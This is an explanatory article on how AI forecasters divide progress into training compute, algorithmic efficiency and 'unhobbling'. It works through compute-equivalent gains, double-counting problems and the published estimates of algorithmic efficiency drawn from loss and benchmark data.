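# Separating unhobbling from algorithmic efficiency in accounts of AI progress

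## The three-way division of AI progress

Unhobbling is a term in AI forecasting for changes that let a language model apply abilities it supposedly already has, such as having it work through a problem in steps before it answers. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, introduced the term in June 2024. Forecasters often list unhobbling as one of three causes of progress, along with more computing power for training and more efficient algorithms, which reach the same result with less computing power. Efficient algorithms and unhobbling are both improvements in method, and many methods fit either description. Any forecast that adds the two together therefore depends on whether they can be distinguished.

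### How developers make and run a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (its weights, or parameters) that turns a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers train it in stages. In pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, the model predicts text over billions or trillions of examples, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about language and the world, but it only continues text, so a user who types in a question may get back a list of similar questions. A model's training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it.

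Post-training covers all the training that follows. One form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare the model's answers and further training moves the model towards the kind they prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reported that raters preferred the answers of an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion and no such training. Reasoning training, which came later, also uses reinforcement learning, but it rewards correct answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding, and the model learns to reach them through long chains of intermediate steps.

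Inference is the use of the finished model. The model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and every token requires operations, so inference compute grows with the length of what it writes. Chain-of-thought means having the model write out intermediate steps before its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight worked examples into the prompt of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. Without any change to its weights, the model reached the best accuracy then recorded on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. Tools are outside programs a model can call, such as a web browser or a code interpreter. Scaffolding is the software around the model that plans its steps, calls the tools and passes results from one call to the next.

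### Effective compute

Forecasters need a common unit to compare a bigger computer with a better algorithm, and they usually use effective compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020) gave an early definition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that the number of operations needed to train an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 network, had fallen by a factor of 44 by 2019. From 2012 to 2018, the factor was 25, and the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. They multiplied these two figures to get a 7.5-million-fold growth in effective compute. This is how much more compute a developer with 2012 methods would have needed to reach 2018 results by scaling up, with some tuning "but nothing more clever than that".

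In symbols, with *C* for training compute and *A* for the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date, effective compute *E* is:

*E* = *A* × *C*, and so log₁₀ *E* = log₁₀ *A* + log₁₀ *C*

The logarithmic form is why forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten and half an OOM is a factor of about three. On this scale, gains that multiply each other can be added. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, illustrates the same idea with a graph of a model's capability against its training compute. A better algorithm or better data moves the whole curve to the left, and the distance it moves is the efficiency gain. Epoch AI concedes that this picture is too simple, since it assumes that the old and new curves are parallel.

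Researchers can't count *A* directly, as they can count operations. They estimate it by holding some measure of performance fixed, which makes effective compute a relative metric, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) points out. The estimate depends heavily on the measure chosen. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in machine translation over three years, compared with the 44-fold gain in image classification over about seven. They also believed that their method missed most of the progress, because it measures reductions in the compute needed for something systems could already do. When a system does something for the first time, there is no earlier system to compare it with. They guessed that such new capabilities might be worth another factor of 100 or more. Unhobbling is one way to fill this gap between measured efficiency gains and what people mean by progress.

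### Aschenbrenner's categories

The division appears in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner's long series about the approach of artificial general intelligence. Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, argues in the chapter that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He reaches this conclusion by "counting the OOMs" (orders of magnitude) under three headings.

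Compute is the simplest of the three and grows as developers train on much bigger computers. Algorithmic efficiencies are improvements that multiply the effect of that compute. Unhobbling is based on the claim that models learn a lot of raw capability in training but are hobbled in using it. Aschenbrenner gives the example of a person who must answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would do badly, but would do much better with a scratchpad, even though they would know no more mathematics.

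He divides what he calls algorithmic progress into two kinds. "Within-paradigm" improvements produce better base models. If a new architecture reaches the old performance with a tenth of the training compute, that is one order of magnitude (OOM) of efficiency. "Paradigm-expanding" or "application-expanding" improvements unlock what base models can do. He lists RLHF, chain-of-thought, scaffolding, tools, longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better post-training in general. He adds that many of these need only a fraction of the compute that pre-training does.

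The best evidence he offers for a separate category comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. On METR's set of agentic tasks, the GPT-4 base model scored 5%. The version with OpenAI's original post-training scored 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised this to nearly 40%. The base model was the same throughout, so the rise can't have come from a larger or more efficient pre-training run. But post-training changes a model's weights, so the 15-percentage-point gain from OpenAI's original post-training could reflect new skills or better use of existing ones. Describing the gain as "unlocking" assumes that the base model already had the skills, which the scores don't establish.

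### The arithmetic

For the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, Aschenbrenner took his compute figures from Epoch AI: about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP for GPT-2 and between 8 × 10²⁴ and 4 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. He gives the growth as 3,000-fold to 10,000-fold, or 3.5 to 4 OOMs. (Dividing the numbers as they stand would put the lower end nearer 2,000.)

The efficiency figure is less certain because leading developers had stopped publishing their efficiency gains, so he worked from a trend. Research on image classification estimated the gain at about 0.5 OOMs a year between 2012 and 2021, and Epoch AI had a similar estimate for language models. At that rate, four years would add 2 OOMs. He allowed for as little as 1 OOM because GPT-3 was mostly a scaled-up GPT-2 and OpenAI says it finished pre-training GPT-4 in 2022, which leaves closer to two years of algorithmic progress to count. Adding compute to this range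 of 1 to 2 OOMs gives a total of 4.5 to 6 OOMs, or a factor of about 30,000 to a million.

| | GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5–4 OOMs | 2–3 OOMs |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1–2 OOMs | 1–3 OOMs, best guess about 2 |
| Sum of the two | 4.5–6 OOMs | 3–6 OOMs, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling | "major" gains, from base model to chatbot | step-changes, from chatbot to agent |

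The forecast in the right-hand column has the same structure. The best guess of about 5 OOMs relies on a high estimate for compute. If efficiency contributes 2 OOMs, hardware and spending must contribute about 3, and Aschenbrenner thought 2 very likely but something closer to 3 only plausible. He expected the result to be another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Unhobbling would add to that jump and turn the chatbot into something like a remote colleague.

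Neither column includes unhobbling in its total. The chapter sets out to trace all three kinds of progress in units of effective compute, but Aschenbrenner calls unhobbling the hardest to quantify and admits that it is "hard to put these on a unified effective compute scale" with the rest. He still judges the gains to be "at least on a roughly similar magnitude" as those from compute and efficiency. Read literally, that could mean anything from 1 OOM, the low figure for efficiency, to 4, the high figure for compute. Including it would change the total for GPT-2 to GPT-4 from 4.5–6 OOMs to 5.5–10.

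He does draw one quantitative conclusion, that algorithmic progress of both kinds may account for most of the gains on the current trend. If compute and efficiency each contribute 0.5 OOMs a year, any gain from unhobbling brings the algorithmic share above half.

An early reader's digest, *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1*, filled the blank in the table, reporting that unhobbling magnified effective compute by about 2 OOMs, with very large error bars. Aschenbrenner's text gives conversions for single techniques, for instance more than tenfold for chain-of-thought on mathematics and reasoning problems, but does not add them up into a total for the whole category. Researchers now call such conversions compute-equivalent gains, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the benefit of an improvement.

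### Double counting and leftovers

How one draws up these accounts affects regulation as well as forecasts. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, reports that published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Over four years, that is about 2 orders of magnitude at the low rate and about 7 at the high rate. A government that regulates AI with a training compute threshold would have to lower the threshold at the same pace, and at the high rate it would soon be trying to monitor very small computers. Epoch AI attributes much of the uncertainty in such estimates to scarce data and doubtful statistical assumptions, but two accounting problems would remain even with good data.

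The same improvement can be counted under two headings. Suppose a new model matches an older one on a benchmark with a tenth of the training compute, and a factor of three in that saving comes from RLHF. The measured efficiency gain is one order of magnitude (OOM), which already includes RLHF. A forecaster who then adds half an OOM of unhobbling for RLHF gets 1.5 OOMs and has counted RLHF twice. *Situational Awareness Summarized Part 1* raised this possibility about Aschenbrenner's own figures, asking whether some of the efficiency gains he reports might be due to chain-of-thought and RLHF. The answer depends on what the efficiency estimates included. One could avoid the overlap by not converting such techniques into OOMs at all. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) does roughly this, classing RLHF, reasoning and tools as changes "not really quantifiable" as efficiency. But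 then an important part of progress has no number and can't be included in a total.

The other problem concerns what is left over. Economists have long estimated technical progress as the Solow residual, the part of economic growth that remains after they subtract the contributions of labour and capital. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that researchers usually estimate algorithmic progress in AI the same way, as the rise in capabilities that growth in training compute does not explain. Efficiency is thus often a residual already. A three-way division can easily produce another one, since whatever compute and efficiency together fail to explain has only one heading left to go to:

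unhobbling = measured progress − compute − efficiency (all in OOMs)

Unless unhobbling is measured separately, this equation balances whatever the facts are, and any error in the other terms becomes an error in the unhobbling estimate. Aschenbrenner's range for efficiency gains between GPT-2 and GPT-4 is one order of magnitude wide, so the residual could change by a factor of ten on the same evidence, even if nobody's beliefs about chain-of-thought, RLHF or tools changed.

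## Converting an improvement into training compute

Forecasters measure the benefit of chain-of-thought in test-score points and the size of a training run in operations, so they need a conversion to compare the two. The usual one is the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare post-training enhancements, a broad label for anything that improves a model after its initial development. These include prompts and scaffolding, which involve no training, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and usually more specialised dataset.

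### The procedure

The conversion has four steps:

1. Train a model with compute *C* and measure its performance *p* without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p*∗ of a model that has the same training compute *C* and also has the enhancement.
3. Estimate the training compute *C′* at which a model without the enhancement would reach *p*∗.
4. Divide the second amount of compute by the first: CEG = *C′* / *C*.

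Each training run should be compute-optimal, meaning that it divides compute between model size and amount of data in the way that gives the best result. Otherwise the ratio partly measures how poorly the compute was divided. The extra compute in step 3 also has to go into general pre-training. If it went into training on the subject of the test, we would be comparing the improvement with another specialised method instead of with scale.

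Suppose that scores on some test rise by 10 points for every OOM of training compute, and that a model with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 50. Chain-of-thought raises its score to 60. Without chain-of-thought, a model would need 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60, so the CEG is 10, or one OOM. On a second test, where compute has the same effect, chain-of-thought adds only 2 points. That is worth a fifth of an OOM, and the CEG is 10^0.2, or about 1.6. In general, if scores rise by *b* points per OOM:

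log₁₀ CEG = (*p*∗ − *p*) / *b*

Because the CEG is ten to the power of this fraction, a small error in the scores or in *b* can become a large error in the CEG. Davidson and colleagues did the same calculation for a method of checking mathematical solutions one step at a time. A model with roughly 200 times more pre-training compute scored 72%, while the smaller one scored 52%, so 20 percentage points corresponded to a factor of 200 in compute. The checking method added 8 points, which gives a CEG of 200^(8/20), or about 8. If it had added 12 points, the CEG would have been 24.

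### The 2023 survey

Davidson and colleagues relied entirely on results from other researchers' papers, which seldom tested enough models to fit a curve, so most of their CEG estimates are lower bounds. According to their appendix, they looked on each benchmark for a smaller model with the enhancement that beat a larger model without it. If the larger model took nine times as much compute to train, the CEG must be more than 9. When several pairs qualified, they generally used the highest compute ratio. For a single enhanced model, this gives the tightest bound, but across enhanced models of different sizes, it also favours the size at which the enhancement helped most.

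The survey sorts enhancements into five overlapping types: tools, prompting, scaffolding, solution choice (generating several answers and picking one) and data (better material for fine-tuning). Most of the compute-equivalent gains were above 5, and many were above 20. Epoch AI, which collaborated on the survey, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 "for relevant benchmarks". Fine-tuning usually took less than 1% of the original training compute. The figures are best read as a record of what these techniques did for GPT-3, PaLM and the first GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

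| Enhancement | CEG | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; 1 (no gain) on translation | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain-of-thought (prompting) | over 9 on many benchmarks | none | up to 10 times |
| LATS agent (scaffolding) | over 10 on coding | none | about 80 times |
| Verification (solution choice) | over 26 on mathematics | about 0.05% | 200 times |
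| Data cleaning (data) | about 5 on two easier benchmarks; over 67 on two harder ones | about 10% | unchanged |
| InstructGPT (data) | over 3,900 on following instructions; 1 (no gain) on many language benchmarks | about 0.3% | unchanged |

Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator and a question-answering system. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, on tests of facts, mathematics and dates. On question answering, the model it beat had only 7 times its training compute. It showed no significant gain on translation, even though it could call a translator.

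Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of chain-of-thought from Wei and colleagues' PaLM results. On GSM8K word problems, writing out the steps helped the 62-billion-parameter PaLM more than scaling up to 540 billion parameters did. All the PaLM models trained on the same amount of text, so the larger model used about 9 times as much training compute, which puts the CEG above 9. On a letter-joining puzzle, chain-of-thought helped more than scaling from 8 billion to 540 billion parameters, which puts the CEG above 67.

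The CEG does not count the extra inference compute that these gains require. The chains of thought were up to ten times as long as the plain answers, though a smaller model uses less compute per token. A 62-billion-parameter model that writes ten times as much therefore uses roughly as much compute per question as a 540-billion-parameter model that answers directly. In this case, chain-of-thought saved training compute but little or no inference compute.

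Verification has a more uneven trade-off between training and inference compute. A 6-billion-parameter model writes 100 candidate solutions to a problem, and a copy of it, fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions, picks the best. On GSM8K, this beat a 175-billion-parameter model that was also fine-tuned on such problems and had taken about 26 times as much compute to train. But the method uses 200 times the small model's normal inference compute, which is about seven times as much per question as the large model uses.

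The survey's agent figure comes from LATS (Language Agent Tree Search), scaffolding in which a model tries actions, looks at the results and searches for the best sequence. GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so the CEG of more than 10 relies on outside estimates that GPT-4 used ten times as much as GPT-3.5. For a question-answering benchmark, Davidson and colleagues had only two data points to estimate the effect of scale. These implied a gain of 15 points per OOM, and LATS scored 39 points more than an earlier agent, which gives a CEG of about 400. They rightly call this estimate very uncertain, since a slope of 20 points per OOM would have given about 90.

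The data-cleaning example is Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific papers whose mathematical notation was kept during cleaning. The smallest Minerva, with 8 billion parameters, beat the 540-billion-parameter PaLM on two hard benchmarks, hence the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of more than 67. A fitted line gave a point estimate of 1,700 on one of them, MATH, a set of competition problems. The estimate rose to 1.2 million when Minerva also generated many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these numbers were implausibly high and took them as a sign that a straight line did not fit. Minerva's fine-tuning also required the most compute of any in the survey, about 10% of the amount used for pre-training.

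### InstructGPT

InstructGPT has the widest range in the survey. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on human demonstrations of following instructions and then applied RLHF. Based on human raters' preferences, Davidson and colleagues judged that the demonstrations were worth more than a 30-fold increase in model size and RLHF more than another 130-fold. Multiplying the two gives the CEG of more than 3,900. (In a footnote to the same passage, they multiply 4 by 130 instead and get 520.) On three benchmarks that test truthfulness and summarising, the InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters beat GPT-3 with 175 billion, for a CEG of more than 130. Many other language benchmarks showed little or no gain.

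In OOMs, these results are about 3.6, 2.1 and 0. The first falls within Aschenbrenner's estimate of 3.5 to 4 OOMs for the whole growth in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Yet InstructGPT was clearly not that far ahead of GPT-3 in general, or it would have gained on the other benchmarks too. Davidson and colleagues call the preference figure overly optimistic, because RLHF trains a model to increase rater preference. The CEG is high partly because making a base model larger is a very inefficient way to get it to follow instructions.

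### What the figure depends on

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) compares the gain from an improvement with the gain from more compute, so on any benchmark it can be large because the improvement helps a lot or because compute helps very little. A 2-point gain has a CEG of about 1.6 if scores rise by 10 points per order of magnitude of compute, but 100 if they rise by 1 point. Researchers also choose which benchmarks to report, and they are more likely to include a comparison with larger models when it makes their method look good. Davidson and colleagues suspect that the highest CEGs may be partly due to this selection and may not carry over to other tests.

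CEGs also vary from one family of models to another. Davidson and colleagues made a second estimate for chain-of-thought, using the results of newer models with 52 and 175 billion parameters on eight benchmarks. On seven of the benchmarks the CEG was between 1.2 and 2, far below the earlier estimate of 9. They say this is because fewer of the new tests involved mathematics or symbols, and because some PaLM models had trained on too little text for their size. Scaling up PaLM therefore helped less than it should have, which made chain-of-thought look better by comparison.

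On the eighth benchmark, AQuA, chain-of-thought raised the larger model's score by more than 10 percentage points, yet the formula gave a CEG of 0.05, which would imply that chain-of-thought was equivalent to a 95% cut in training compute. This happened because the larger model did worse than the smaller one without chain-of-thought, so the fitted line sloped downwards and the formula matched a better score to a smaller model. Davidson and colleagues dismissed the result as meaningless.

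When the two models come from different families, as with Toolformer and GPT-3, the ratio also reflects every other difference between them. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), a later paper that uses the CEG, notes that its estimates can't account for differences in training data because developers often keep the details private.

The threshold, or the performance level at which models are compared, matters even when everything else stays the same. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers, the design behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older kind of network. It measured performance by loss, a model's error in predicting text, so lower is better. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a loss of 3.4, and 29 times less to reach 2.5.

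Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) gives a starker case from image classification, where the time it takes for the required compute to halve can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the performance threshold. For example, a halving time of 6 months means a fourfold efficiency gain every year, while a halving time of 60 months means a gain of about 15%. Researchers can avoid choosing a threshold by fitting one statistical model to all levels of performance at once. Ho points out that this takes a lot of data, which is rarely available, and assumes a particular mathematical relationship between compute and performance that is unlikely to hold exactly.

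### Scaling the old method up or the new one down

Ho also points out that there are two ways to measure progress between, say, 2020 and 2024. One could ask how much more compute the 2020 algorithms would need to match the 2024 ones, or how much less the 2024 algorithms would need to match the 2020 ones. The answers can differ, though people often treat these as the same question, and Ho expects the difference to matter more when the dates are further apart.

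In the worked example, the old method scores 50 at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 10 points per OOM. Suppose the new method scores 60 at 10²⁴ FLOP and gains 20 points per OOM. The old method needs 10²⁵ FLOP to score 60, so the compute gain is a factor of 10. The new method needs half an OOM less than 10²⁴ FLOP to score 50, so the compute gain is a factor of about 3. The two answers agree only if the curves are parallel, which means the compute gain is the same at every scale.

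Davidson and colleagues calculate CEG by scaling the old method up, though they describe the reverse as "equally valid". Gundlach and colleagues do the reverse, defining CEG as the reduction in compute that the new method allows. Hernandez and Brown's 44-fold gain in image classification also comes from scaling new methods down, to the level of AlexNet. A forecaster who adds a CEG for chain-of-thought to an efficiency estimate like theirs is therefore adding figures measured in opposite directions. This doesn't matter if the curves are parallel, but Ho noted that there was little reliable experimental evidence on how far the two measures diverge.

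### Improvements that compute can't match

Step 3 of the procedure has no answer if models without the improvement level off at a score below *p*∗, because no amount of training compute will get them to *p*∗. Gundlach and colleagues call the CEG undefined in such cases, or informally speak of "infinite" compute.

This is common with tools and scaffolding. A language model alone can't synthesise a chemical or play Minecraft, however much compute went into training it, but models with suitable scaffolding had done both by 2023. For this reason, Davidson and colleagues gave no CEG for many agents. They suggested comparing one agent design with another, but there was little data for this at the time. This is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner's forecast, because the next big unhobbling he expected was the change from chatbot to agent, where a conversion into training compute is least likely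 to exist.

Even where a CEG exists, it usually applies to one kind of task. More pre-training tends to make a model better at almost everything, while a calculator makes it better at arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues note that a CEG of 5 on one benchmark therefore doesn't make an enhancement as useful overall as five times the training compute. Some enhancements, such as chain-of-thought and majority voting among answers, are fairly general, but their gains still differ a good deal from task to task.

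A single number for a technique has to be an average over tasks, so it depends on the mix of tasks. In the worked example, chain-of-thought was worth 1 OOM on one test and 0.2 on the other. Equal weights give an average of 0.6 OOMs, or a CEG of about 4. If the second test counts three times as much as the first, the average is 0.4 OOMs, or a CEG of about 2.5. In *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, Eli and Joel used the survey's figures to look at future gains, and warned that their write-up contained a lot of guess-work.

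### The same unit for every kind of change

Davidson and colleagues consider their individual estimates noisy but think the estimates together show that cheap enhancements can match one or two OOMs of extra pre-training. That seems right for the tasks they used, many of which involved mathematics or coding. On the broader tests in their second estimate, chain-of-thought was worth only about 0.1 to 0.3 OOMs. With the CEG, a forecaster can put a prompt and a training run on the same scale and compare how much each helped on a given test, which isn't possible with raw scores.

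The procedure for calculating a CEG is the same for any kind of change. Gundlach and colleagues apply it to network designs and training procedures, which are clear cases of algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applies it to reasoning training, estimating how much more pre-training compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and calls it a standard way to measure algorithmic innovations. A new architecture and a new prompt could both have a CEG of 10 on the same test, and that number wouldn't show whether the model had learned more or made better use of what it had already learned.

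The choice of performance measure affects which improvements are counted. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes that developers compare their progress by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) observes that this figure, which comes from the pre-trained model, doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

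This reinforcement learning would have a CEG of 1 if measured by loss and a much higher CEG if measured by the capability score. A forecaster who measures efficiency by loss would therefore leave it out of the efficiency total. But this sorts improvements by the stage of training at which they happen. Unhobbling requires that GPT-4o already had the abilities o3 displayed, and neither measure shows whether it did.

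## What estimates of algorithmic efficiency already include

Forecasters take the efficiency term from studies of many models released over several years, rather than adding up the compute-equivalent gains of single techniques. These studies estimate how fast the training compute needed for a given performance is falling. Their estimates may already include the gains from RLHF, tools or long reasoning, depending mostly on how the researchers measured performance.

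### Two methods

One method tracks the least training compute that any model has used to reach a chosen level of performance. The researcher finds the first model that reached that level, then each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. On a logarithmic scale, the compute used by these models should fall roughly along a straight line over time, and the slope of the line is the rate of progress. If the first model took 10²⁵ FLOP and a model released two years later took 10²³, the compute required fell tenfold per year.

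This method needs few assumptions, but each line is based on only a handful of models, and the rate depends on the chosen level. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used three older language models as the levels to match. The compute needed halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 6.9 months for Gopher and 5.9 months for GPT-2, which correspond to yearly gains of about 1.7, 3.3 and 4.1 times. Releases close together can also produce absurd rates. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. As a yearly trend, that would be a gain of 5¹², or more than 200 million times.

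The other method fits an equation to all the models at once. A simple version is:

*P* = *k* log *C* + *b* (*Y* − *Y*₀) + *ε*

*P* is performance, *C* is training compute, *Y* is the release date in years and *Y*₀ is a reference date (the logarithm is natural). The first term captures the effect of scale, so *k* measures how much performance rises when compute grows and methods stay the same. The second term captures everything that raises *P* over time at a given amount of compute. This includes better architectures and cleaner data, but also post-training, longer reasoning and practice on the benchmarks. The error term *ε* covers the remaining differences between models, such as those due to one developer's better methods or a mistaken compute figure.

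A year of progress adds *b* to performance. Multiplying compute by e^(*b*/*k*) would add the same amount, so that is the yearly efficiency gain. With *b* at 0.3 and *k* at 0.17, the gain is about 6. With *k* at 0.12, it is about 12, because when less of the observed progress is attributed to compute, more has to be attributed to the passage of time. The equation contains no information about particular algorithms and uses the date as a proxy for all of them, so *b* is a residual by construction.

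### Estimates based on loss

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues relied mainly on the second method. They collected results for 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and measured performance by loss on three standard collections of text, two of them from Wikipedia. Their equation splits the effect of compute in two, since developers can spend it on a larger model or on more data:

*L* = *u* e^(−*a*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) / *N*^*α* + *v* e^(−*d*(*Y* − *Y*₀)) / *D*^*β*

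*L* is loss, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants to estimate. Loss falls as *N* and *D* grow. It also falls over time, because the first term shrinks at a rate of *a* and the second at a rate of *d*. The number of parameters needed for a given loss therefore shrinks at a rate of *a*/*α* a year, and the data needed shrinks at *d*/*β*. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the compute needed shrinks at the sum of these two rates.

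The fitted values give about 0.06 for parameters and 0.90 for data, or 0.96 in total, which is a 2.6-fold gain per year. The headline result, a median over many refits, is that the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). This is a 2.7-fold gain per year (1.8 to 6.3), which most later work rounds to 3. The split between parameters and data is much less certain. Neither *a* nor *d* alone differs significantly from zero, and fits with a larger gain from one have a smaller gain from the other.

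Even the total is less certain than the interval suggests. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation, and the ten that predicted best had a combined interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. With updated data, Epoch AI now gives an interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year, with the same central estimate. The trend implies a gain of about 22,000 times over the nine years from 2014, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain as large as 10,000 times.

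The estimate covers improvements to pre-training. The largest was the transformer, for which the same data give a CEG of about 7 (95% interval 3.3 to 46), or around a fifth of the nine-year gain on a logarithmic scale. Developers also discovered that they had been making models too large for the amount of data they trained on. Correcting this was equivalent to using 1.75 to 4 times as much compute, depending on model size. The total also includes better data, because the equation doesn't separate it from better use of the same data.

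Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues deliberately left chain-of-thought, better fine-tuning and search out of their estimate. These techniques, like RLHF and tools, would hardly lower a model's loss, because they do little to help the model predict the next word of a Wikipedia article.

Longer context is an exception. Aschenbrenner counts it as unhobbling, but it also improves next-word prediction because the model can use more of the preceding text. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues did not control for context length. They roughly estimate that the yearly reduction in loss from longer contexts was 10% to 60% of the reduction from algorithmic progress. Their measure comes closest to excluding unhobbling, but it probably still includes some.

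### Estimates based on benchmark scores

Benchmarks respond to much more than loss does, but models often reach near-perfect scores within months, after which the benchmark can't register further progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues dealt with this by combining 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into one scale of capability. They assumed that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve, rising from 0% to 100% as the model's capability increases relative to the benchmark's difficulty. This let them compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. On this scale, frontier capability rose by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

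To turn this into an efficiency gain, they needed *k*, the effect of compute alone. They estimated it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, because models of the same generation share their algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. The average *k* was 0.168. After they subtracted the effect of compute from each frontier model's capability, the remainder rose by 0.297 a year. The efficiency gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or a factor of about 6 per year.

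That figure averages over very different results. The first two generations of Llama gave 5 and 4 times a year, but Llama 3.1 gave 20, and the confidence intervals together run from 1 to 50. Ho, Denain and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. They also tried several other approaches:

| Approach | Efficiency gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
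| *k* from Llama models (main estimate) | 6× | 1–50× across generations |
| Same, following the most efficient models instead of the most capable | 9× | 3–40× |
| Least compute to reach a fixed capability | 10× (median) | 2–400× |
| Regression on compute and date together | 20× | 7–40× |
| *k* from all models, without regard to date | 2.7× or 3.5× | 1.1–6.5× or 2.6–4.8× |

The last two rows use the same kind of data but differ by a factor of six or more. When *k* is estimated from all models regardless of date, it is too high, because newer models have better algorithms as well as more compute, and *k* includes some of the benefit of the better algorithms. Including the date in the regression should correct this, but compute and algorithms improved together, so the data provide little basis for separating their effects.

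All these figures include the effects of post-training, because the scores come from finished models. Ho, Denain and colleagues used each model's highest score when it had scores under several settings. In their data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. They excluded scaffolds built for a particular benchmark, but many scores came from outside sources with different set-ups, so the figures probably include some gains from scaffolding.

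Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used METR's time horizon as the measure of performance. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled human needs, that an AI agent completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, which gives:

growth of algorithms = (growth of horizon / *s*) − growth of training compute

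where *s* is the percentage by which the horizon grows when compute rises by 1%. Models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families put *s* at about 0.45. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled about every seven months, so effective compute must have grown about 14-fold a year. If training compute grew fourfold, algorithms account for the other factor of 3.5. Their own estimate is also 3.5, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

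Whitfill and colleagues' estimate includes post-training, which they consider an advantage over the loss-based estimate. Scaffolding can contribute as well, because METR tests models as agents. The weak point is *s*, which comes from only two model families. There were also signs that the benefit of compute levelled off for the largest models. Because the formula divides by *s*, a lower value would mean faster algorithmic progress.

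### The catch-up estimate and the dispute over it

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, December 2025) gives the highest rates. Scher used the first method, with an index that averages ten benchmarks, and drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. The models dated from March 2023 to September 2025. The slopes ranged from about 2 to about 30,000 times a year, with a median of 16. An average using weights that Scher chose by judgement was 57, which he rounded to 60. After considering other evidence, he settled on 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

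The index scores include gains from thinking time. Scher used each model's result at its highest reasoning effort and did not count the inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 50 on the index with reasoning and 41 without. Its recorded training compute is the same either way, so those nine points appear as gains in training efficiency.

One of Scher's checks suggests that thinking time isn't the whole explanation. He compared Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which was released 7.5 months later. The newer model took about an eleventh of the training compute and scored higher on the index with reasoning on. It also wrote about seven times as many tokens, and Scher estimated that it cost about ten times as much to run through the index. But the two base models performed about equally well without any reasoning, so pre-training and its data could account for most of the reduction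 in training compute, at least for this pair. That reduction is equivalent to about 46-fold a year.

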